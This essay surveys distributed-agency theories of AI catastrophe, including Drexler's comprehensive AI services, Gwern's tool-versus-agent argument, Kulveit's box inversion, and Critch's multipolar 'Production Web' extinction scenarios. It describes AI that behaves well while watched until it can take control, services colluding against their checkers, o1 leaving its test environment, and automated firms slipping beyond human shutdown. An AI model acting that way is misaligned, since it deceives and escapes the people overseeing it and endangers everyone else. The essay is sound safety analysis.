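# AI catastrophe without a single responsible agent: distributed-agency accounts in AI safety research

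## What does it mean for a catastrophe to have no single agent behind it?

Distributed-agency accounts of AI catastrophe are theories in AI safety research that attribute the danger of advanced AI to networks of AI systems, companies and states. They differ from an older and better-known picture, in which one machine pursues its own goals and overpowers the people who try to stop it. In these accounts, people could lose control of their economies and governments, or even die out, although nobody planned it and no single machine, firm or government could have caused it. The idea developed in blog posts and policy articles during the 2010s and drew on economics, political science and the study of industrial accidents.

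### The takeover story

The older picture is the goal-directed agent model, in which advanced AI is one system that chooses actions to advance its own goals. In the standard story, engineers train a very capable system and unknowingly leave it with a goal that differs from what they wanted. Researchers call such a system misaligned. The system predicts that its makers would correct it or shut it down if they knew, so it behaves well while they are watching. It also seeks money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the story its best-known form, called this tendency instrumental convergence. Eventually the system is strong enough to act openly, and it takes a lead that no government or rival can overcome.

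In *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) observed that most papers on such risks had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Andrew Critch and David Krueger had already questioned that focus in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They wrote that Bostrom's argument seems to depend on an AI that behaves roughly like a rational agent, and that a technology could be unstoppable without meeting that condition. They compared such a technology to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of gradual loss, treated them as a new class, distinct from the conventional accounts of a rapid seizure of control.

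### An everyday case

In distributed agency, many interacting people, organisations and machines produce an outcome that none of them controls alone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use coffee as an example of how an economy serves people. People in rich countries can buy coffee on almost any day of the year, though nobody is in charge of making that possible, because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas each do their part, mostly for their own benefit.

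Coffee also illustrates a relational picture of agency, the view that what an actor can do depends on its relations to other people, machines and institutions, not only on its internal properties. A skilled barista can't serve coffee if the beans are stuck in port. A customer's influence depends on such relations too. Growers thousands of kilometres away respond to her taste because she has money, and she has money, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, mainly because she can do useful work. If a machine takes over her job, the growers have less reason to care about her taste, even though her intelligence and her liking for dark roast haven't changed.

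### Cause, intention and explanation

A writer who says that nobody is behind a catastrophe may mean that no single agent causes it, that no agent intends it, or that the best explanation of the process mentions no particular agents. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of diffuse responsibility. Trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They say no one firm was primarily responsible. Yet each program was pursuing an objective its owner had given it, so the crash involved many goal-directed agents, at least in a thin sense of the term. A larger catastrophe could likewise involve thousands of AI systems that plan, bargain and deceive, without any one of them causing it. Proof that AI systems have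 goals would therefore not refute a distributed-agency account.

Whether a catastrophe has a single agent behind it is a separate question from whether anyone intended it. A single company can cause widespread damage without anyone intending it by releasing a popular product that turns out to be harmful, a type of risk that Critch and Russell label "worse than expected". A thousand depositors who all want a bank to fail may bring it down by withdrawing their money on the same morning, though none of them could do it alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by intent and, separately, by "polarity", meaning whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions among several.

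The claim about explanation is the most ambitious. Critch developed it in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes one imagined disaster in two ways. In one description, many agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. In the other, humans gradually lose control of the world and then die out because of competitive pressure to produce. Critch holds that both descriptions can be true at once, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, and he advises against treating the competitive process itself as an agent.

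Explaining a catastrophe by pressure is useful if the outcome would be the same with different companies and machines. In the coffee trade, when one shipping firm goes bankrupt, another carries the beans, so the identity of the firm explains little about why coffee reaches the shop. Anyone can check this, because firms do go bankrupt. But a catastrophe happens once, if at all, so nobody can rerun events with different companies and machines, and the claim has to rest on analogy and models of competition.

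The lack of a single agent behind a catastrophe does not settle who is to blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. A few actors can also be responsible for preventing a harm that has many causes. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned responsibility for preventing most risks primarily to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are judgements about who ought to act, and they provide little information about who causes the risks. Similarly, airline passengers bear much of the danger of flying, while manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent crashes.

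### Structural risk

In the late 2010s, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which is harm that arises from actors' positions relative to one another and the incentives those positions create.

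Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. European armies travelled by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped to start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like without proving that the railways were one.

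The distinction affects where people look for a remedy. Someone investigating misuse or an accident looks for a person whose better conduct would have greatly reduced the danger, such as a criminal or a careless engineer. In a structural case, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

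AI can change the incentives that states and companies face, for instance by making missile submarines easier to track. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve AI. Incentives also affect how companies build AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

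The Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes, so the three categories of risk can overlap. According to a note in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, reserving the term "structural" for cases where such causes are especially important would leave the category with vague boundaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. In systemic risks, responsibility is spread across many actors and systems.

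An older dispute about technology lies behind these examples. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. Social shaping is the view that people and institutions influence what a technology becomes and does. A determinist can argue that timetables left ministers no choice in 1914, and a believer in social shaping will answer that general staffs wrote the timetables. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that technology and society influence each other. Writers on distributed agency sometimes lose that balance and make competition between firms or states look like a force of nature, although it consists of people's decisions.

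### "Meditations on Moloch" and the ascended economy

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander named this force Moloch in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch". He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander argues that a system can persist even if everyone in it hates it and nobody is keeping it going. Competitors get a chance to gain an advantage by giving up something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they gave up is gone. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and make art in their spare time. Their population grows to ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect then abandons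 art to spend more time looking for food. Its members survive better than the others, and after some generations no rat makes art.

The essay also uses coffee as an example of competition doing people some good. An Ethiopian plantation competing desperately with its rivals would sacrifice almost anything for a slight edge, but it cannot let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot cut wages too far or Ethiopians will stop working there. A robot that picked coffee better and more cheaply would remove the plantation's need for workers, and therefore the pressure to treat them tolerably.

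Alexander's proposed escape is odd for a forerunner of the distributed-agency accounts, because he puts his hope in a single superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. In the field's terms, he prefers a unipolar future, in which one actor holds decisive power, to a multipolar one, in which several powerful actors coexist. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness can triumph if they are 95 per cent selfish. This is plausible for people who can shun or punish cheats, but it applies less well to the rats, since the artistic ones die out whatever their motives.

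Two years later, in *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagined how replacing people with machines might end. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, and each step raises profits. An automated investment fund comes to own the company, and its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could show every sign of growth while serving nobody. The smallest version has only two firms. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses mining robots to get steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment.

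Alexander himself doubted parts of this. Companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so he thought a closed loop should form only by accident. He also expected superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. A further objection, from *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), is that robots cannot multiply without human approval if humans own the ore. But ownership is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an owner who gets a good price will usually sell, and a ban on selling needs someone who can enforce it. Alexander illustrates the enforcement problem with a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a bounty for computing power, so that a government would find no company to close. Both essays are thought experiments, and Alexander's guesses are almost all they offer on how likely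 these scenarios are.

### Containment

The flash crash did no lasting damage on this scale because people stepped in afterwards and reversed it. In these theories, containment means the ability of human institutions to keep the effects of AI within limits people accept and to reverse them, not the technical isolation of a system, such as cutting it off from the internet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* defines the opposite condition strictly: a technology is unstoppable if no group of humans alive at the time could halt or reverse its effects, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Institutions can fail to contain a technology that is far from unstoppable in this sense. Competitors could escape many of Alexander's traps if they all agreed to, but they stay because they cannot reach or enforce the agreement.

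Obedient machines would not guarantee containment either. Researchers use the term "single-single alignment" for one AI system doing what its one user or owner wants. The trading programs of 2010 may each have come close to this until they interacted.

Locating agency in a network gives some reason to expect that institutions can contain AI. If the power of AI depends on suppliers, customers, courts and electricity companies, people can push back at each of these points. States have also acted together before, as when they signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But courts and governments are part of the network too, and the competition that drives companies also puts pressure on them.

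In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is a growing set of services, each limited to particular tasks, rather than a single agent. Critch tells stories of multipolar failure in which competing automated companies use up what humans need to live, though none of them sets out to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces the human participation these depend on. Drexler's model was largely reassuring at first, while the other two accounts are warnings, so researchers who agree that no single agent need be in charge still disagree about how worried to be.

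## Can advanced AI take the form of services rather than one agent?

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is the earliest and most hopeful of the three accounts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to outperform people at practically every task without any single system having plans of its own. He did not describe a catastrophe. He mainly argued that problems about what AI systems might choose to do were relatively tractable, which left the question of what humans might choose to do with them.

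### Bounded tasks

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program takes in a text and produces a version in another language. Knowing more psychology, history and chemistry might make the program better than any human translator, but its task would still end once it had delivered the translation.

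Drexler draws on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He points out that a highly intelligent machine could therefore have a goal as limited as translating one page by noon, though people usually cite the thesis to explain why such a machine might pursue something monstrous. The translating machine would have no use for money, extra computing power or protection from interference, because pursuing them would only delay the translation. In his view, instrumental convergence applies to goals that are unlimited in scope and concern the indefinite future. He did, however, expect the organisations that use AI services to pursue money and power eagerly.

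Drexler also disputes the common assumption that optimising a system harder makes it more dangerous. A car optimised for racing, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Spare abilities use memory and computing time, so engineers remove them when they optimise a system for a narrow job and penalise its use of those resources. Drexler writes that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path".

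### Automated research

Drexler argues that a set of limited services can amount to general intelligence because one of the services is developing new ones, which meets needs that no existing service covers. He notes that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. In people the two go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. A training process does the learning, and the resulting program can stay fixed. The ability to learn anything can therefore lie in the development process, while each product only performs its own task. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he avoided because people hear it as meaning an agent.

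His argument for rapid progress is that if advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit, they will also automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Each part of the research that speeds up then helps to speed up the rest. When he wrote, researchers already had software that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what it should search through. He expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

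In Drexler's account, this feedback happens across research and development, where many separate tools and teams already improve one another's work. In the takeover story, it happens inside one machine that rewrites itself. Drexler did not expect the process to be slow, and he concluded that ordinary dangers such as crime, system failures and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people thought.

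Self-driving cars illustrate why he considered a machine that learns only from its own experience a poor design. A manufacturer that pools the records of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. With 100,000 cars on the road, a fleet can collect ten years of one car's continuous driving in under an hour. If engineers promptly correct each new kind of error, any particular car has at most a 1/N chance of encountering it. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete on safety or performance.

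### Designing a factory

Drexler describes a general scheme for engineering design using AI services. If it were used to design a bicycle factory, a conversational service would ask the managers what they want, and they might answer that they need 40,000 frames a year from a riverside site. A second service would turn the conversation into a formal specification, with limits on cost, noise and water use, and ask about anything the managers left vague. Design services would then generate plans, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again.

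Other services check the results, one for structural faults and another for cheaper ways to do the same thing. A third uses a model trained on a large body of human opinion to predict which features people will dislike, and it predicts that the town will object to lorries at night. The managers review several options, with their costs and risks, and choose one. Separate services then order steel, schedule the builders and guide the cranes. When the factory opens, the developers of the design service use data on the factory's performance to improve the next version.

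No system in this chain has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. Drexler points out that an all-purpose agent that had learned engineering would have to do the same work. Putting all of that work inside a single system would only make it harder to see. The managers' decisions are also part of the work, because the design is meant to give them what they want.

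The scheme depends on the checkers being honest. A design service might learn to produce plans that managers approve rather than plans that work. Drexler proposes scoring each plan by how well the factory would do if the managers accepted it, with no credit for persuading them. He admits that competition between developers may still reward appealing but bad advice. Designers and critics could also collude, but he considers collusion fragile when the critics have different knowledge and jobs and keep no memory of earlier dealings with the designers.

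### Agents as products

A world of services would still contain agents such as self-driving cars, which Drexler counts as useful products. But he denies that anyone needs a general, self-improving agent to get general capabilities. He argues that a machine able to improve itself to a superhuman level would first have to be good at AI development. Its makers could use that skill in ordinary research, divided into separate parts that they can inspect, and sell the results. Customers would then be able to buy the same capabilities as services before anyone could build the general agent.

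This argument is about incentives. Drexler thought somebody would probably still build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of building AGI. But he expected the agent to appear in a world that already had very capable AI services, including security services that could restrain it.

A further worry is that a large enough collection of services would amount to one agent anyway. The reasoning often starts from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as though it assigned a number, or utility, to each outcome and maximised the expected value of that number. The inference is that any highly capable system must be maximising something on a grand scale. Drexler replies that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts satisfies them, and so does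 one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first. There is also no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one utility for the group. And a client who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one agent.

These points show that a group of services need not behave as a single agent, though a particular group still might. Drexler treated the conditions for avoiding this as a subject for further research.

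### Advantages claimed and dangers conceded

Most of the safety advantages come from building a system out of separate components. Engineers can test each component alone, in many settings, before using it for something important. They can limit the information and computing power it receives and return it to an earlier state after each job. None of this requires understanding the inside of a neural network, which is usually unintelligible. Engineers can also infer some of what a system lacks from what they never gave it. Drexler remarks that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

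CAIS is partly a description of how companies develop AI and partly advice to keep doing it that way, so its advantages depend on developers continuing to build separate, limited parts. Drexler thought it fortunate that the description and the advice agreed, since people adopt safety measures more readily when they do not slow the work. In a passage on biomedical research, he writes that if safety need not greatly slow development, unsafe development is best regarded as a risk from bad actors.

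The report has a chapter on the "ample risks" that remain. Services that can build anything can help people build dangerous agents or commit crimes. They can take away people's jobs or privacy while providing something that other people legitimately want. They can also please the people they harm, and Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships and to prolong conversations as much as possible. Connected services might also begin to act like an agent although nobody designed them to, and he saw no clear line between agents and other systems. He found it particularly hard to deal with the possibility that people would deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

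### Do tools become agents?

Demand for money-making agents is a problem for the claim about incentives. A company that wants a bridge can buy a bridge-designing service, but a person who wants to be richer has an obvious use for a machine that looks for opportunities anywhere and acts on them without supervision. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of demand is typical.

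Gwern argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to keep AI in the form of tools. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would also drive the car. Gwern replies that directions are a poor substitute for what customers want, which is to be at their destination.

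The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, a human overseer who accounts for half the delay limits the firm to twice its present speed. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

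The other half of the argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to run an experiment will often learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by answering and then taking no further action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources available, the plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of those resources.

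Much of this is compatible with CAIS. Drexler accepts that some AI products will be agents, and claims only that their jobs can be limited. A self-driving car, for example, can satisfy its customer just by driving him to his destination. The disagreement is over whether people or machines will make the larger decisions. Drexler agrees that machines will take over where speed is vital, as in trading and missile defence. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed in them and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A manager in a hurry could quickly choose one of those options by intuition.

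The bicycle factory example suggests that both are partly right. If the managers deliberate for two weeks in a two-year project, deliberation takes about 2 per cent of the time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up all the other work could make the project at most about fifty times faster, so the managers have little reason to give up the decision now. But as machines shorten the other work, the same two weeks become a larger share of the total, and a rival that skips them gains more. Drexler's distinction therefore holds best while the machines are still fairly slow.

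Another defence of tools is that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict existing text, and that this model is not an agent until someone builds one around it. Gwern thinks such a model is already close to being an agent, because people wrote the text in pursuit of their own aims, and a model that predicts it well also learns to imitate someone pursuing an aim. He says he thought this danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an OpenAI text-prediction model, could imitate an agent.

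*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that training for effectiveness itself makes systems more driven. Its examples include a test in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This is evidence of initiative on an assigned task, but it does not establish that the model had a lasting goal of its own, and the case against limited services needs evidence of something closer to such a goal. The page also gives a simpler reason to expect agents: users want them, and companies make money by selling them.

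Critics also pose a dilemma for Drexler. If developers divide intelligence into small enough services, each may be too weak to matter. If one service is strong enough to do the difficult part, such as inventing a new technology, it may pose the whole alignment problem by itself. In the factory this would be the design service, since a creative search through possible plans could produce a dangerous one. Drexler's answer relies on limiting the purpose of the search and having independent critics examine the results. Whether that is enough depends on how well training can confine such a service to its purpose.

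### Box inversion

Jan Kulveit, who was later first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, takes Drexler's picture seriously but finds it less reassuring. In *Box inversion revisited*, written in October 2023, he compares two ways of imagining the danger. In the takeover story, engineers keep a powerful machine in a box and fear that it will escape. In a world of AI services, the danger comes from the economy outside, and people need a box to protect them from it. Kulveit hypothesizes that most problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other. The name comes from a geometric operation that turns a circle inside out, moving and distorting shapes but preserving whether they cross.

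One pair of problems concerns classification. Researchers who study a single powerful machine worry that its concepts may not match human ones. In a service economy, the corresponding problem is deciding which services are dangerous. It is easy to know how to respond to a customer who orders "a service to destroy the world". It is harder when a customer who may be a hostile state trying to build advanced AI orders a ferrofluidic vacuum rotary feedthrough, a seal that lets a shaft turn inside a vacuum chamber. Kulveit gives the European Union's AI Act as a real case. Officials spent years classifying AI by its applications, and then ChatGPT appeared, with abilities that depended largely on the scale of its training and could serve almost any application.

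The original post, *Box inversion hypothesis*, pairs a machine that manipulates its operator with services that addict their users, a danger Drexler had already listed. The post also pairs unwanted optimisers that emerge inside a machine with the competitive traps that Scott Alexander called Moloch.

Kulveit considers one pair of problems the hardest. The first is keeping a machine corrigible, meaning that it continues to accept correction as it grows more powerful. Researchers fear that nothing in the process of becoming more capable favours this. The counterpart in CAIS concerns the security services that are supposed to stop dangerous agents and protect people. Kulveit warns that these services could be overwhelmed by more powerful systems, become a dictatorship, or develop into something so unlike a human institution that nobody understands what they are doing. This is a serious criticism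 of Drexler, who relies largely on other services to restrain the dangerous agents that services might produce.

The hypothesis is much less exact than its geometrical name suggests. Kulveit published *Box inversion hypothesis* unfinished, hoping that someone else would describe the ideas more clearly, and two or more years of further thought had not given him a satisfactory formal version. The ecosystem version of a problem may also be easier to solve than the single-agent version. Drexler expects large failures to follow smaller ones from which developers can learn, and a society with thousands of services would have many chances to observe small failures. A single machine that hides its aims until it can win might provide none. Kulveit nevertheless guessed, without offering a calculation, that most of the unmitigated existential risk lay on the ecosystem side. He was fairly optimistic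 that a company could get a system of roughly human ability to do almost what the company wanted.

### The forecast and the present

Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report, also entitled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes its core idea as predicting how general intelligence will come about by looking at how people develop AI now and extrapolating. A weakness of this method is that the way people develop AI can change. A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a forerunner of today's large language models. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions.

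Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and found that its abstract model still fitted well. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and was surprised that a single general technology was providing many of them. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one broad model to a narrow role with extra training or just instructions. He had also argued that packing many abilities into one agent would be needlessly complicated, but he now wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents seemed more directly accessible than he had thought, and likely to be developed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer than an "open agency", his later term for an organised group of AI systems with separate roles. He expected misaligned humans to be the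 main threat.

By June 2025, Drexler was arguing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer, one of his current themes is that coordinated small models could beat large ones on narrow tasks, which would make superintelligence both nearer and safer.

In 2026, the same general model can translate, write software and plan a journey, so the claim about translation systems and vehicle paths no longer holds for the systems people mostly use. This removes part of the safety case, because developers can no longer assume that a system lacks the abilities its job doesn't require. They have to rely on training and restricted permissions to keep it to that job.

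Using one model for every service can also weaken the checks between them. In a present-day version of the bicycle factory, the designer, the critic and the purchasing service might all be copies of one model with different instructions, and a flaw in the model could lead the critic to overlook the designer's mistake. Drexler had cited a similar argument against the older picture: several all-purpose agents might be too alike to provide independent checks on one another. He said in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training and instructions, and that they need not give them shared memory or let them communicate. These measures cost money, which a company can save by using one model for everything.

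Companies also sell agents that work on a task for hours with little supervision. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let these agents use outside software and exchange work with other agents. They are products, as Drexler predicted, and most are given tasks that end. But Gwern was right that customers would prefer agents. Each customer is free not to buy one, but the industry may still come to depend on them.

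Drexler's forecast about research has held up better. In his 2023 review, he noted that developers were already using language models to help train language models, for instance by replacing some human feedback with feedback from a model. He added that the fast, self-reinforcing progress in basic research he had described had not yet happened.

Using general models to help build their successors fits the idea that AI speeds up AI development through a research organisation. No model has to rewrite itself while it works, because a separate training process produces each new version. The development process and its products remain distinct, as Drexler wanted. But he had pictured a varied set of specialised tools, whereas here the same kind of system both does the development work and is the product of it.

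## How could competition destroy people when nobody intends it?

Critch's stories of multipolar failure begin with companies that hand decisions to machines because their competitors are doing so. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told the main story several times, changing who does what and when, but every version ends with human extinction. He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, for a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps.

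### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who does what. The people in front do more to choose the route, but they can change places with the people behind several times and the group will still get to dinner.

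A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic. If only one person in a walking group knows the way, the group may keep going despite many distractions, but not if she goes home. A process can also be agent-agnostic without being robust, as when anyone in the group could lead but they all give up as soon as it rains.

Critch suspects that a control loop sustains any robust process of this kind. A control loop corrects deviations from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. On the walk, a person who falls behind sees the others ahead and hurries. In an economy, a company that produces slowly loses customers to faster ones, so production keeps speeding up even though nobody is steering it. Someone who has found the control loop can predict the general direction of events, such as machines replacing people, without knowing which jobs will go first.

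Critch thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop some dangerous processes, and might even be harder than changing the way society is organised. Similarly, to keep one person on the walk away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her to leave her friends.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanks for his input on the concept, commented on the post as tkgilbert. He advised looking beyond what particular firms do to roles, such as producer and consumer, and to the structure of the market, including its monopolies, its unions and whether regulators serve the industry they oversee. He thought multipolar failure was most likely to happen through a form of market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

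### The Production Web

Critch's main story is the Production Web, which closely resembles Alexander's ascended economy. In the first version, technology companies sell "management assistants", programs that analyse a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff for them. It soon replaces some chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

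Automated companies negotiate faster than others, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and the group can then operate without outside help. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

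In this scenario, most people benefit at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is encoded in a large network of numbers that developers tuned when the software was new, and nobody can read it. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out. Researchers disagree about whether AI that really served its owners could behave like this.

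Auditors fail first in this version. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so their deals leave no trail that people can follow. This assumes that governments allow the switch, when they could refuse to let a company trade without readable accounts. The courts fail next because they judge competition cases by the consumer welfare standard, under which it is hard to show that a company selling excellent goods at very low prices has harmed anyone. That would defeat an antitrust case, but it doesn't explain why a town whose river had run dry couldn't sue under some other law. Finally, governments fail to shut the companies down because people depend on them and because their facilities have strong defences. Critch explains how the dependence arises, but not how the companies became able to hold off an army.

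In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The first product writes software from plain-language instructions, and companies use it to create programs that negotiate for them. Later, one company develops a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next. Automation begins in a different department, but slow companies still lose to fast ones, and the web forms as before. Critch repeats the first version's account of how governments fail, so the second version gives no new reason for their failure.

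The two versions make clear what Critch means by an agent-agnostic process, but they can't establish that the real economy is one, because he chose both endings.

### Banks and regulators adapt

Institutions do better in the third version. Banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to company objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries must follow or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive.

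This is the most convincing institutional failure in the post, because each government has an understandable reason for what it does. But Critch assumes that governments can't agree on common rules. He mentions policy research showing that there have also been races to the top and to the middle, and that competition is likely to vary by industry. If the largest economies jointly kept strict rules, a company that moved to a lax country might lose its best customers.

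Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023 with different objectives for the companies. Their software pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which it learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes the companies less alien, since they harm people by doing what executives already do, but faster.

Critch and Russell divide the process into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
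2. Institutions hand control to AI because automation makes them faster, and because fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies.
3. People fail to agree on when, and how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and they become harmful.

Incentives explain the second and fourth steps quite well, but the third step has less support. Critch and Russell write that conditions change too gradually to provoke collective action. This is plausible while the damage is slight, but less plausible once food and water are running short.

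Their example of an industry that has become hard to control is oil. People built the oil companies and now find them very hard to regulate, partly because the companies interfere with the regulators. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees. Some species eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The tobacco industry, another of their examples, resisted regulation for many years, but many governments did eventually restrict it. Their story also allows for a late success. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down, but doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case, people fight the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

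Critch and Russell conclude that auditing companies one by one would not be enough, because the harm may come from how the companies interact. They propose that one or more institutions monitor the behaviour of algorithms worldwide and assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. They warn that regulation in only a few places may merely determine where harmful algorithms operate, as happens in the version with adaptable banks.

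### Robots with votes

People could also lose control of an economy that their institutions fully understand. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. In its "unintentional" scenario, robots become popular as assistants and friends, partly because they are patient listeners. Many of them argue fervently that they are conscious, because their makers trained them to or their owners asked them to. More and more countries grant them legal rights, and some let AI systems stand for election.

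In one scenario, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They promise to give their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops, and people have neither the money nor the votes to prevent it. Farming ends, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

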